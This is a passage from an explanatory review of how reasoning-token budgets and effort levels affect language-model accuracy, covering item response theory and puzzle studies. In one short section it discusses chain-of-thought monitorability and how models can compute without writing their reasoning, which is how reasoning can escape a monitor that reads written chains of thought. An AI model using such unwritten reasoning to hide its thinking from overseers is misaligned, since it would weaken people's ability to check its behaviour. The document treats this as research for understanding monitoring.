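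Accuracy was 92.0%, 90.0% and 89.3% respectively, which Verma attributes to random variation. The larger Qwen3-30B-A3B showed the same pattern, with averages of 397, 479 and 565 tokens and no clear trend in accuracy. These problems are easy for both models, so extra reasoning could still help on harder ones.

Carlon and colleagues found even weaker adherence over a wider range. They told Qwen3-14B to stay within limits from 512 to 16,384 tokens while it answered GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. As the limit increased, the median length rose only from about 3,740 tokens to 3,925. The model stayed within the 512-token limit 1.9% of the time. The prompt shortened typical reasoning by 12% to 17%, but the specific limit made almost no difference.

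The researchers could identify the stated limit with more than 90% accuracy from the model's internal activations at the end of the prompt. Once reasoning began, their accuracy mostly fell to chance. The limit therefore seems to be encoded at the start but to have little influence on when the model stops.

A plain instruction worked better than a numerical one. When Carlon and colleagues asked for concise reasoning and an early usable answer, the median length on MMLU-Pro fell from 1,083 tokens to 679. With a cut-off of 512 tokens, accuracy rose from 59.7% to 63.5%. Some of this gain came from responses that now finished before the cut-off. But accuracy also rose by 2.7 points on questions where the response was cut off both with and without the instruction, so the instruction seems to have improved the early reasoning too. With a cut-off of 2,048 tokens, there was no clear gain.

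### Effort levels and unspent budgets

Even a budget that the software enforces may have little effect if the model rarely reaches it. Preet, Lin and Patel (2026), in *ReasonLab*, tested models on ten sets of multiple-choice questions, with token budgets of 1,024 for low effort, 8,192 for medium and 24,576 for high. At medium effort, the models in their budget comparison averaged between 590 and 1,611 tokens per question, or 7% to 20% of the budget.

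| Model | Gain from no reasoning to medium | Gain from low to medium |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 12.74 points | 0.57 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2.10 points | 2.10 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | No setting without reasoning | 2.02 points |
| GPT-5 | No clean comparison | 0.48 points |

Preet and colleagues conclude that turning on reasoning matters much more than enlarging the budget. This holds for GPT-5.4 but not for Claude Sonnet 4, which scored 68.11% both without reasoning and at low effort, where it used an average of 406 tokens. All of its improvement came between low and medium effort.

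Between low and medium effort, reasoning grew by an average of 342 to 788 tokens per question, even though most of the larger budget went unused. The lower setting must therefore have restrained the models on some questions, since a budget well above the average reasoning length can still be too small for the questions that need the most reasoning.

When Preet and colleagues requested no reasoning, GPT-5 still reasoned on 18.2% of the questions, using an average of 1,369 tokens on those. They therefore excluded GPT-5 from their estimate of the effect of turning reasoning on. Without the token logs, they would have credited reasoning with a 16.86-point gain over a baseline that already included some reasoning.

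A lower effort level could make a model reason more efficiently, or it could make the model stop sooner. Carlon and colleagues tested this with two GPT-OSS models. Whenever a low- or medium-effort run finished, they cut the high-effort run on the same question to the same length and compared the answers. The lower-effort answers were 14.5 to 26.3 points more accurate. But the lower-effort runs had finished their reasoning, while the researchers had interrupted the high-effort runs, so the gap isn't clear evidence that lower effort is better.

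The researchers then stopped every run at 512 tokens and separated the finished runs from the unfinished ones. Most of the lower levels' advantage came from questions where the lower-effort run had finished and the high-effort run had not. Where both were unfinished, the differences were small and mixed. High effort could still be more accurate once its runs finished. Stopping sooner accounts for most of the early difference in scores, but effort affects more than the stopping point, since a classifier could identify the effort level from the first 64 tokens with 70% accuracy.

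Developers can also train a model to choose better when to stop, which works much better than lowering a cap. In *Settle* (2026), Qwen3-4B with a cap of 16K averaged 4,829 tokens and scored 95.23%. Lowering the cap to 4,096 reduced the average to 3,115 tokens and the score to 87.70%. After training in when to stop, the model averaged 2,904 tokens and scored 94.73% under the original cap. Although the two methods used similar numbers of tokens overall, a lower cap shortens only the longest attempts, whether or not they have reached an answer. A trained model can stop once it has settled on the right answer, which *Settle* reports is common well before the reasoning ends.

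### Reasoning that the model doesn't write

A reasoning budget limits only written reasoning, but a model also computes within its layers. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) links the ability to reason without a chain of thought to pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. OpenAI found that models are better at this kind of reasoning when they have lower perplexity, a measure of pretraining progress that falls as a model predicts text better.

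Some architectural changes have the same effect. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects further evidence for the link with perplexity and mentions reports that GPT-6 Astra is a looped transformer. Such a model passes its data through the same layers several times, so it can do more computation before it writes a token.

Unwritten reasoning complicates comparisons between models. A newer model may solve a question without writing out its reasoning when an older one needed several hundred tokens, so the same reasoning budget doesn't represent the same amount of reasoning in both. Unwritten reasoning might also explain part of the gap between GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4 in *ReasonLab*, because a model that already does well without writing has less to gain from it, but Preet and colleagues did not test this. Comparing several budgets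 on a single model avoids the problem if the tester records the tokens spent and whether each answer was finished.

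## Does a larger budget make the question easier or the model more able?

Suppose a model solves a question 50% of the time at low effort and 71% at high effort. We could say that the question has become easier for the model, or that the model has become more able. Item response theory, a statistical model that exam designers use, puts difficulty and ability on one scale. It can't always distinguish between the two descriptions, but it helps to separate a general improvement from one that is larger on particular questions.

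### Ability and difficulty on one scale

The theory works with odds. A test-taker who answers a question correctly 80% of the time has odds of 4 to 1, and the natural logarithm of 4 is about 1.4. This number is the log-odds, and its unit is the logit. Log-odds of zero mean a 50% chance. The two-parameter version of the theory is:

log(P / (1 − P)) = a(θ − b)

P is the chance of a correct answer, θ is the test-taker's ability and b is the question's difficulty. The discrimination, a, is how sharply the chance of success rises with ability. When θ equals b, the chance is 50%. If a is 1, the chance is 73% when θ is one unit above b and 88% when θ is two units above. If a is 2, the chance is 88% when θ is one unit above b. In the simpler Rasch model, every question has the same a.

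Researchers can't observe ability (θ) or difficulty (b) directly, so they look for the values that best fit the results of many test-takers on many questions. Liu, Gala and colleagues (2026) point out in *BRIDGE* that only the difference between θ and b matters. Adding 1 to every ability and every difficulty changes no prediction, so the scale has no natural zero.

Raising a model's ability θ by 0.9 gives exactly the same predictions as lowering every question's difficulty b by 0.9. If a larger budget helps evenly across all questions, "an easier question" and "a more able model" therefore describe the same fact, and no experiment could distinguish them. Researchers usually hold b fixed and let θ vary with the budget, so they attribute a fall in a question's apparent difficulty to a rise in the model's ability. They can test whether a single rise in θ accounts for the results on all the questions,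 or whether some questions become easier relative to others.

### Effort levels as separate test-takers

Patel, Rezende and McClain (2026) at Meta applied this approach to reasoning budgets in *GIM*. Experts wrote 820 new problems, which Meta kept private until after the tests so that no model could have trained on them. One problem presents a letter dated October 1955 and asks which building hosted the meeting it describes. The letterhead has a ZIP code, but ZIP codes only came into use in 1963, so the meeting probably never happened.

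Of the study's 53 test-takers, 52 are pairs of a model and an effort level, so the same model at low and high effort counts twice. The other is a pilot study of people working with AI. Five AI judges marked the answers, often with partial credit, so the formula predicts a score between 0 and 1 instead of the chance of a correct answer. It also corrects for how lenient each judge is.

| Model | θ at low | θ at medium | θ at high | Gain, low to high |
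|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.14 | 0.76 | 1.06 | 0.92 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | −0.91 | −0.63 | −0.03 | 0.88 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | −0.76 | −0.13 | −0.02 | 0.74 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.85 | 0.65 |
| GPT-5 | −0.04 | 0.36 | 0.58 | 0.62 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.60 | 1.05 | 1.21 | 0.62 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.03 | 1.35 | 1.47 | 0.44 |
| Claude Opus 4 | −0.92 | −0.84 | −0.63 | 0.29 |
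| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −0.91 | −0.81 | −0.71 | 0.20 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −0.16 | −0.07 | 0.01 | 0.17 |

The models that gained most added about 0.6 to 0.9 units, comparable to the gap between two distinct frontier models. Claude Opus 4.6 was slightly behind the smaller Claude Sonnet 4.6 at low effort and ahead of it at high effort. Most models gained more from the first increase in effort than from the second, but Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite gained more from the second. Gains nearly disappeared at the top of the range, where GPT-5.4 Pro added 0.012 units between high and extra-high effort, well within the margin of error. With a = 1, that raises the chance of a correct answer by at most 0.3 percentage points on any question.

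In these estimates, Patel and colleagues treat blank answers as missing instead of wrong. GPT-5.4 left more answers blank at extra-high effort than at high, mostly because long runs are more likely to time out or hit a length limit. Its plain average fell from 0.620 to 0.616, but its θ, which excludes blanks, rose from 1.21 to 1.23. Excluding blanks is reasonable for measuring what longer reasoning does when it finishes. But it assumes that the model would have done as well as usual on the questions it never answered, and it may have been stuck on those.

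### An even gain that looks uneven

A rise of 0.9 in θ adds the same amount to the log-odds of a correct answer on every question, but some scores change much more than others. The table applies the formula with a = 1 to a model whose ability rises from 0 to 0.9.

| Difficulty (b) | Chance at θ = 0 | Chance at θ = 0.9 | Gain in points | Share of errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 95% | 98% | 3 | 58% |
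| 0 | 50% | 71% | 21 | 42% |
| 3 | 5% | 11% | 6 | 6% |
| 6 | 0.2% | 0.6% | 0.4 | 0.4% |

The odds of success grow by a factor of about 2.5 in every row. The gain in percentage points is largest in the middle, because the easiest question has little room to improve and the model still usually fails the hardest. The easiest question has the largest share of its errors removed. Finding the largest percentage-point gains on questions of medium difficulty therefore doesn't show that reasoning acts differently on easy or hard ones.

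The difficulty at which the gain peaks also depends on the model. If a stronger model goes from θ = 3 to θ = 3.9, its accuracy rises 21 points on the question at b = 3 but only 3 points, from 95% to 98%, on the question at b = 0. Two studies could therefore disagree about which questions benefit most simply because one tested a stronger model.

The figures are less extreme when discrimination (a) is low. In GIM, the median a is close to 1, but a is lower for very easy and very hard problems. With an a of 0.3, chosen for illustration, the same rise in ability would increase the chance of answering the question at b = 6 correctly from 14% to 18%.

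In *CurveShift*, Meng, Wang and colleagues (2026) found a real case in which models improved evenly across tasks but seemed to have improved at long tasks in particular. They used results from METR, a group that evaluates AI models, on software tasks sorted by how long people need for them. Before o1-preview came out in September 2024, the success rate on tasks of 15 to 60 minutes rose by 6 percentage points a year across successive model releases, and afterwards it rose by 37 points a year. On tasks of under a minute, progress slowed from 10 points a year to about zero.

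The researchers then fitted a Rasch model, with fixed task difficulties and a single ability that rises over time. It predicted a rise of 39 points a year for the 15-to-60-minute tasks and 2 points for the shortest, so a steady rise in one ability can explain most of the apparent shift. The fit was far from perfect, though. For tasks of 1 to 4 minutes, it predicted 31 points a year, but the actual rise was 17. For tasks of more than four hours, the AI models improved by 21 points a year against a predicted 13, which could mean that newer models had an extra advantage on those tasks.

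### Evidence of a change in relative difficulty

To show that a larger budget does more than raise a model's ability (θ), researchers need to find questions whose difficulty changes relative to the others. Psychometricians call this differential item functioning. Researchers can test for it by estimating the model's ability at each budget from one set of questions, predicting its results on another set, and looking for questions where its results improve by more or less than predicted.

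*CurveShift* applies this kind of test to generations of models. Meng and colleagues tested 66 models on 1,055 programming-contest problems that people had already labelled easy, medium or hard. They estimated each model's ability from the easy and medium problems only, then used that estimate to predict its results on the hard ones. Models released after September 2024 beat the prediction by about 0.40 logits, enough to raise a success rate from 18% to 25%.

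This result depends on the discrimination parameter, a, of the hard problems. If a is higher for them than for the other problems, the same increase in ability improves performance more on the hard problems, even if relative difficulty doesn't change. The extra gain would disappear if a were about 1.22 times as high for the hard problems, but the researchers estimate that it is 0.83 times as high. The newer models also differ from the older ones in training and size, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of longer reasoning.

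The same test can compare any two conditions. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) compares English questions with their translations. On MGSM, a set of grade-school math problems, an average of 48.3% of the items changed difficulty relative to English, and the average shift was 1.14 logits. Counting the items that change difficulty between low and high reasoning effort would answer much of this section's question, but no one seems to have published such a count.

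A simpler sign that relative difficulty has changed is that a different budget raises success on some kinds of question and lowers it on others. A rise in θ alone can't do this, because a is positive and a higher θ therefore improves the chance of success on every question. Senthil Kumar (2026), in *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts*, found this pattern in five sizes of Qwen3, using 541 prompts with checkable instructions, such as writing exactly 100 words or using no commas. Turning reasoning on raised success by 5.3 points on instructions that require planning across the whole answer, and lowered it by 8.5 points on those that require an exact local form.

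Senthil Kumar sorted the instructions into these groups after seeing the Qwen3 results, which probably exaggerates the contrast. But the groups also moved in opposite directions in all four models from Tencent's Hunyuan family. Much of the loss seems to come from a change in the length of the final answer, since the loss was only about 2 points among pairs of answers with similar lengths.

Individual reversals are weaker evidence. In *Who Thinks Best Depends on How Long You Let Them*, Guedes de Souza and Panisson (2026) ran four models with caps from 64 to 4,096 tokens. Even after they excluded answers cut off by the cap, 3% to 19% of questions went from right to wrong at some higher cap. They attribute this to overthinking. But they had set the models to always choose the most probable token, so an answer that finishes within 512 tokens should be the same under a cap of 1,024, unless the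 model is told about the cap. Many of the reversals may therefore be variation between runs, which would also fit their finding that 86% to 94% of the affected questions reversed in only one model.

One category of question can also gain much more than another when both improve. Ku (2026), in *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, tested Claude Opus 4 with reasoning on and off on 1,037 questions from the American law school admission test. Reasoning raised accuracy by 3.9 points to 98.0% in logical reasoning, and by 0.2 points to 97.8% in reading comprehension. The ceiling on accuracy doesn't explain the gap, which remains when the gains are converted to log-odds (about 1.1 and 0.1). Reading comprehension was the easier section for the model without reasoning, but the two were about equal with it. However, the model made few errors, with only about ten in reading comprehension whether reasoning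 was on or off.

### Do GIM's categories share one scale?

The formula uses a single ability, θ, for each test-taker across all questions. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) calls this a standard assumption of the theory, although versions with several abilities exist. If the assumption held exactly for GIM, an extra step of effort would raise θ equally in every category of problem, but the gains, averaged across models, differed between categories.

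| Category | Low to medium | Medium to high |
|---|---|---|
| Spatial and intuitive | 0.42 | 0.12 to 0.13 |
| Quantitative reasoning | 0.37 | 0.22 |
| Logical reasoning | 0.31 | 0.26 |
| World knowledge | 0.17 to 0.31 | 0.12 to 0.13 |
| Constraints | 0.17 | 0.21 |

Spatial problems gained the most from the first step but were among those that gained the least from the second. Constraint-following problems gained the least at first, then nearly caught up with quantitative reasoning. World knowledge gained little from the second step, which makes sense because a model can't reason its way to a fact it doesn't have.

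The one-scale assumption is therefore only approximately true, but it describes most of what happened. All the listed categories gained from both steps, and the largest difference between them, 0.25 logits, is worth about 6 percentage points on a question of medium difficulty. The difference between separate skills could be larger, because most of the problems draw on several skills but are categorized only by the main one. For example, a spatial reasoning problem may also need world knowledge.

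The fit is much looser for individual problems. The formula explains 64% of the variation in the transformed scores, and the typical error is 2.24 logits. Where it predicts a score of 50%, an actual score of 10% or 90% would be unremarkable. Some of this error is random variation, and some arises because the transformation stretches perfect and zero scores. The estimates of θ are still precise because they average over hundreds of problems. But one problem could become much easier or harder relative to the rest at high effort without visibly changing θ.

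### Difficulty for whom?

The b in GIM comes almost entirely from model scores, since the pilot study of people working with AI counts as only one of the 53 test-takers. A high b means that models do badly on a problem, though people might find it easy. *Position* (2025) calls the general issue measurement invariance, which means that a test measures the same thing in different groups. It proposes fitting the same statistical model to human and AI answers separately and checking whether the parameters differ.

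Difficulty for models and difficulty for people sometimes agree well. Liu and colleagues estimated b from models' results on METR's software tasks and found that the logarithm of the time people needed rose nearly linearly with b (R² = 0.81). Each extra unit of b corresponded to about 2.3 times as much human time. Those tasks range from single actions to long projects, which makes a strong relationship easier to find. On the Korean exam, where the questions are much more alike, examinees' error rates matched model accuracy much less closely.

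Item response theory can hide a mismatch between a model's score and a question's difficulty, because it estimates difficulty from the models' answers. If nearly every model failed to unscramble an anagram of "yummy", the anagram would get a high difficulty parameter (b), and another failure on it would look normal.

A budget that only raises θ can't correct such a mismatch either. Suppose a = 1, and b is 0 for an anagram people find trivial and −3 for one they find hard. When θ rises from 0 to 0.9, the model's error rate falls from 50% to 29% on the trivial anagram and from 5% to 2% on the hard one. The model still fails the trivial one far more often.

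## Which questions gain most from a larger budget?

A larger budget usually raises accuracy most, in percentage points, on questions that a model already solves some of the time. Roughly this pattern would appear if the larger budget raised the model's ability equally on all questions, so results that depart from it are the most informative.

In 2024, Snell, Lee and colleagues argued that extra computation at answering time, if well allocated, can help more than a larger model. Balachandran, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Scaling for Complex Tasks*, cite them for the finding that the effectiveness of each method of using this extra computation depends on the problem's difficulty.

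### The best budget at each level of MATH

In *When More Thinking Hurts*, Zhou, Ling and colleagues (2026) looked for the best budget at each level of difficulty. (This is not the Zhou group that tested 32 models.) They tested two open models, DeepSeek-R1-32B and s1-32B, at budgets from 500 to 16,000 tokens in steps of 500. They used forced continuation, as in *s1*, to keep each model reasoning up to the budget, then ended the reasoning and required an answer.

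On MATH-500, a set of problems from the MATH dataset, the best budget was about 1,000 tokens for difficulty level 1 and about 7,500 for level 5. Accuracy on level 1 came close to its ceiling almost at once, while level 5 kept benefiting from more tokens. Extra reasoning changed more right answers to wrong ones than the reverse after about 2,000 tokens for levels 1 and 2, and after about 8,000 for level 5.

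These figures describe forced reasoning, in which a budget of 7,500 tokens makes the model continue for thousands of tokens after it would have answered a level 1 problem. The model can stop sooner under an ordinary budget of the same size, so the low optimum for easy problems is mainly a reason not to force a model to continue.

The researchers give fuller numbers for 60 AIME problems, which are harder than most of MATH:

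| Tokens | DeepSeek-R1-32B | s1-32B |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 28.2% | 24.8% |
| 2,000 | 37.8% | 33.2% |
| 4,000 | 46.5% | 41.8% |
| 8,000 | 53.8% | 47.1% |
| 12,000 | 55.8% | 47.6% |
| 16,000 | 54.9% | 45.8% |

Most of the gain comes from the early budget increases, and both models score slightly lower at 16,000 tokens than at 12,000. These drops of 0.9 and 1.8 points are weak evidence that the extra tokens hurt, because on 60 problems they amount to about half a problem and one problem.

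The counts of changed answers that Zhou, Ling and colleagues report for DeepSeek-R1-32B on AIME can't be correct as described. They list 60 changes from right to wrong and 55 from wrong to right at 7,000 tokens, and 79 and 24 at 12,000. Each count is supposed to cover all the changes between that budget and 16,000 tokens, so it should shrink as the starting budget rises, but the right-to-wrong count grows from 31 to 83. The counts also disagree with the accuracy figures. From 8,000 tokens onwards, they show 18 more changes from right to wrong than from wrong to right. On 60 problems, that would cut accuracy by 30 points, but accuracy rose by 1.1 points.

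With a larger budget, the model sometimes changes a right answer to a wrong one. In one combinatorics problem, it had the correct answer, 220, at 4,000 tokens. By 8,000 it had reconsidered the boundary cases and changed its answer to 198. The researchers read 80 such reversals and judged that in 54 of them the model had explicitly reconsidered and rejected a correct answer. These cases show that overthinking happens, but they don't show how often.

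Forcing the length of the reasoning might itself cause the errors, so Zhou, Ling and colleagues also let DeepSeek-R1-32B stop on its own. It wrote more than 8,000 tokens on 312 of 560 problems. Accuracy was 54.2% when the reasoning ran to 6,000 to 8,000 tokens and 47.3% when it ran to 12,000 to 16,000, a decline similar to the one under forcing. The researchers conclude that forcing did not cause the decline. However, the long unforced attempts were mostly on harder problems, with 78% of them on problems at difficulty level 4 or 5. That alone would make accuracy fall with length, even if no attempt had gone on too long.

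### What a 1,500-token limit costs

Wang, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Truncated Reasoning Under a Budget*, tested the opposite case, in which reasoning stops too soon. They ran seven models to completion on 500 questions from SuperGPQA, a graduate-level multiple-choice test with official difficulty levels, then simulated a limit of 1,500 tokens. They kept a model's answer if it had finished within the limit. Otherwise, they returned the unfinished reasoning to the model and required an immediate answer. In a second version, they gave roughly the last 1,000 tokens of the unfinished reasoning to Jev, a separate model that picks one of the listed options without writing any text.

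| | Easy | Middle | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,500 tokens, same model answers | 67.5% | 63.1% | 45.4% |
| 1,500 tokens, Jev answers | 69.2% | 66.9% | 56.1% |
| No 1,500-token limit | 69.1% | 67.7% | 61.0% |

When Jev answered, the limit didn't lower scores on easy questions but lowered them by about 5 points on hard ones. When the original model answered, scores fell by about 2 points on easy questions and 16 on hard ones. The original model's results are a better guide to how a budget affects a reasoning model, because Jev's own knowledge also affects its scores. Jev scored 56.2% on SuperGPQA without seeing any reasoning.

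The loss is larger on hard questions because models hit the limit more often there. With the same model, the limited version cost 52.5% as much as the full run on easy questions but only 19.0% as much on hard ones, so lifting the limit added far more reasoning on the hard questions.

This analysis is exploratory, since Wang and colleagues added it after seeing their main results. The effect of difficulty is also hard to separate from that of subject, because 157 of the 167 hard questions are in science or engineering.

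Even so, the table shows that longer reasoning corrected few errors on easy questions. Lifting the limit removed 29% of the models' errors on hard questions but only 5% on easy ones, and they still missed 31% of the easy questions. The gap in accuracy between easy and hard questions shrank from 22 points to 8, so the models' errors followed labelled difficulty less closely. The labels may be part of the problem, because a graduate-level question can be "easy" and still depend on an obscure fact, and SuperGPQA's levels are not human error rates like those from the Korean exam.

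### Why difficulty alone doesn't predict the gain

Reasoning can help a model much more on one test than on another that is equally hard for it. Wang and colleagues also ran OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna at four effort levels. The last column shows the share of its errors without reasoning that disappeared at high effort.

| Test | None | Low | Medium | High | Errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (graduate science) | 64.9% | 85.1% | 88.1% | 88.1% | 66% |
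| MedQA (medicine) | 91.4% | 95.0% | 95.4% | 95.6% | 49% |
| SuperGPQA (many subjects) | 53.4% | 65.0% | 69.0% | 67.1% | 29% |
| MedXpertQA (expert medicine) | 42.4% | 53.4% | 53.2% | 53.0% | 18% |

MedXpertQA was the hardest test for Luna without reasoning, and reasoning removed the smallest share of errors there. Raising the effort from low to high nearly tripled Luna's average output on the test, from 331 tokens to 924, but didn't improve its score. The seven other models followed a similar pattern. Lifting the 1,500-token limit raised their average score from 72.9% to 88.3% on GPQA Diamond, but only from 47.5% to 48.9% on MedXpertQA.

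A likely explanation is that expert medical questions depend heavily on facts, which reasoning can't supply. Patel and colleagues' results on world knowledge are consistent with this. Balachandran and colleagues found that even within GPQA Diamond, reasoning models did worse on chemistry and biology, although they spent more tokens on those subjects.

On most of these tests, nearly all of the gain comes from the step from no reasoning to low effort. Scores on GPQA Diamond rose 20 points with that step and only 3 more with all the higher effort levels combined. Researchers who compare only medium and high effort could easily conclude that reasoning barely matters.

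### Apple's puzzles

A fixed exam mixes many kinds of difficulty, and models may have seen its questions in training. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple (2025) suspected that models had seen AIME questions, because they did worse on the 2025 exam than on the 2024 one, although human scores suggest that the 2025 exam was easier. *The Illusion of Thinking* therefore tested models on four puzzles that could be made larger without changing the rules.

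| Puzzle | Task | Fewest moves |
|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | Move a stack of n disks to another peg, one disk at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one | 2ⁿ − 1 |
| Checker Jumping | Swap n red and n blue checkers along a line with one empty space | (n + 1)² − 1 |
| River Crossing | Ferry n actors and their n agents across a river, never leaving an actor with another agent unless the actor's own agent is there | 11 for three pairs |
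| Blocks World | Rearrange stacks of blocks into a given pattern | Depends on the pattern |

The researchers compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without reasoning, and DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3, its counterpart without long reasoning. Each model could write up to 64,000 tokens, and a simulator checked every move. They analysed 25 attempts per model at each size.

On small puzzles, the models without reasoning did at least as well as the reasoning models and used fewer tokens. On medium puzzles, the reasoning models did clearly better. On large puzzles, every model's accuracy fell to about zero. The size at which this happened varied between models and was larger with reasoning.

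The number of reasoning tokens at first grew with the size of the puzzle. Near the point where accuracy collapsed, it began to fall, most sharply for o3-mini and least for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, although the models mostly had plenty of budget left. Shojaee and colleagues see this as a limit on how reasoning scales. If they are right, a larger budget wouldn't help such a model on the largest puzzles, because it already leaves much of its budget unused.

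The researchers also checked the solutions Claude 3.7 Sonnet proposed while reasoning about the Tower of Hanoi. With one to four disks, later proposals were less accurate than earlier ones. With five to seven, they were slightly more accurate. With eight or more, almost none were correct at any point.

A revised version of *The Illusion of Thinking* adds that models did no better on the Tower of Hanoi or Checker Jumping when the prompt included the full procedure for solving the puzzle. They still failed at about the same puzzle size. The main obstacle was therefore carrying out the method reliably over many moves, rather than finding it.

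### Impossible puzzles and long answers

*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a comment that Claude Opus largely wrote, disputes that the collapse shows a limit on reasoning. The clearest objection is that River Crossing has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat for three people, yet the study marked models wrong for not solving it. Apple's revision drops those puzzles. It understates the error by describing it as a change in the "puzzle dynamics", but it also points out that most models had already failed with three pairs, where a solution takes 11 moves.

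Lawsen's second objection is that long answers can exceed the token limit. At about ten tokens per move, a 12-disk Tower of Hanoi needs some 41,000 tokens for the answer alone, and a 13-disk one needs 82,000, which is over the limit. This is a good reason to ignore results above 12 disks, which Apple also removed. But the limit can't explain a collapse at around eight disks, where the answer takes only about 2,550 tokens. Lawsen acknowledges the early collapse and suggests that models stop because they predict the answer will be too long, citing one that stopped "to avoid making this too long".

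Apple replied that the models made wrong moves well before length became an issue. With eight disks, the first error typically came at around move 40 of 255. Such early errors are hard to explain if the models can generate the correct moves but stop before listing them all.

Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that would print the solution for 15 disks. They nearly always succeeded, though there were only a few trials. This shows that they knew the method, but not that they could follow it by hand, and programs for this puzzle are so common that a model may well have memorised one. Which result matters more depends on the use, and someone who only wants the puzzle solved is better off letting the model write the program.

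Errors may also compound, since each extra disk in the Tower of Hanoi slightly more than doubles the number of moves. A model that gets 99% of moves right would solve the puzzle 73% of the time with five disks, 8% of the time with eight and almost never with ten. Its accuracy would seem to collapse even though it was just as good at each move.

But this can't be the full explanation, because the error rate seems to rise with puzzle size. An error rate that produces a first mistake around move 40 would also cause about half of all five-disk attempts to fail, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved nearly all of those. Apple also reran DeepSeek-R1 with random sampling turned off, and it still collapsed at eight disks. With sampling on, it solved 18.2% of the eight-disk puzzles and collapsed at nine.

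In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) tested both main objections on a newer model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, with ten trials at each puzzle size. To avoid long answers, they asked for only a few Tower of Hanoi moves at a time and started each request from the current position. The model still began to fail at around eight disks, which is good evidence that output length was not the main cause.

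The River Crossing retest supported the critics. When the researchers used only solvable puzzles, Gemini 2.5 Pro reliably ferried 100 pairs across in a four-person boat, which takes up to 200 moves. Its worst results and longest reasoning came with four or five pairs and a three-person boat. The larger boat probably lets the model repeat one simple routine until everyone is across, while the smaller boat leaves very few workable sequences. The number of pairs and the number of moves are therefore poor measures of difficulty. Apple's own results support this, since Claude 3.7 Sonnet could make 31 correct moves in the Tower of Hanoi but not 11 in River Crossing.

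### Routes, calendars and grid puzzles

Accuracy also falls on other hard tasks, but at very different rates. Balachandran and colleagues at Microsoft tested nine models, including o1, on eight sets of problems. Models trained to reason did better on every set, but their advantage shrank as the problems got harder.

When models had to find a meeting time that satisfied everyone's constraints, they kept writing more as the constraints tightened and held their accuracy fairly well. On a task that asked for the shortest route through a set of cities, the number of tokens levelled off at about the sixth level of difficulty while accuracy kept dropping quickly. A possible reason is that each time slot is easy to check separately, whereas the number of possible routes grows very quickly as cities are added.

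The researchers also spent test-time compute on repeated attempts. They ran GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model, up to 256 times on each route problem and counted the problem as solved if any attempt was right. GPT-4o's score rose from 42% to 95% on an easy set, close to o1's, but did not improve significantly on a hard set. These scores are upper bounds on what a user would get, because the user would need a way to tell which of the 256 routes was best.

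Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) used 21 kinds of grid puzzle at four difficulty levels, from "trivial" to "human hard", with five puzzles of each kind at each level. A generator sets the difficulty by varying the grid size and the number of clues.

| Level | GPT-5 accuracy | GPT-5 tokens | Kimi K2 accuracy | Kimi K2 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial | 83.8% | 4,154 | 77.1% | 10,602 |
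| Human easy | 69.5% | 10,180 | 56.2% | 29,714 |
| Human normal | 58.1% | 17,274 | 41.0% | 43,751 |
| Human hard | 5.7% | 19,862 | 1.0% | 61,307 |

Berdoz and colleagues infer that more computation alone won't solve the hardest puzzles. Their data can't establish this, because they varied the puzzles' difficulty but let each model choose how much to reason. GPT-5 wrote only 15% more on the hardest level than on the one below, and no one knows how it would have scored on the same puzzles with three times as much reasoning. Kimi K2 wrote three times as much as GPT-5 and scored lower, but it is a weaker model.

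One difference from Apple's results is that average length in the table never fell as the puzzles got harder, even where accuracy was close to zero. The drop in effort near the point of collapse may therefore not be a general property of reasoning models. GPT-5 also failed 16% of the trivial puzzles, more than one would expect from a model that solves over half of the normal ones.

None of these puzzle studies includes a model released in 2026, so they can't show where the limit is now. It has probably moved, because the point of collapse already differed between the models Apple tested, and newer models did much better on the longest software tasks Meng and colleagues analysed.

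### How far an even gain in ability explains the pattern

If reasoning raised ability equally on all questions, scores would rise most on those of medium difficulty, which would mostly explain Apple's three ranges. Reasoning may have helped on the largest puzzles even though the models scored zero. In the example from the previous section, the same rise in ability that added 21 points on a medium question raised the chance of answering a very hard one correctly from 0.2% to 0.6%. At 0.6%, a model would still fail all 25 attempts 86% of the time.

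An equal gain at every difficulty can't explain why reasoning models sometimes did worse than models without reasoning on the small puzzles. Part of that result may come from Apple's method, because one analysis gave each model the same total number of tokens, which let the model without reasoning make more attempts.

The gains on SuperGPQA also look uneven across difficulty levels. Lifting the limit multiplied the odds of a right answer by about 1.9 on hard questions, 1.2 on middle ones and 1.1 on easy ones. If the odds on easy questions had also risen 1.9-fold, the models would have scored about 80% on them instead of 69.1%. One reason for the difference is that lifting the limit added much more reasoning on hard questions. Another may be the mix of questions within each level. For example, if the models already knew two-thirds of the easy answers and lacked a necessary fact for the rest,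 a gain in ability would hardly change their average score on easy questions.

If a budget affected only a model's ability, accuracy on every question would peak at the budget where ability was highest. The MATH-500 results depart most sharply from this pattern, with accuracy peaking at 1,000 tokens on level 1 questions and 7,500 on level 5. If that difference is real, some of the reasoning that helps on hard problems does harm on easy ones. But the evidence for the lower peak is thin. Level 1 scores were near their ceiling, so one or two changed answers could move the peak, and the models reasoned for that long only because the software kept them from stopping.

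## Do errors follow human difficulty more closely when a model reasons longer?

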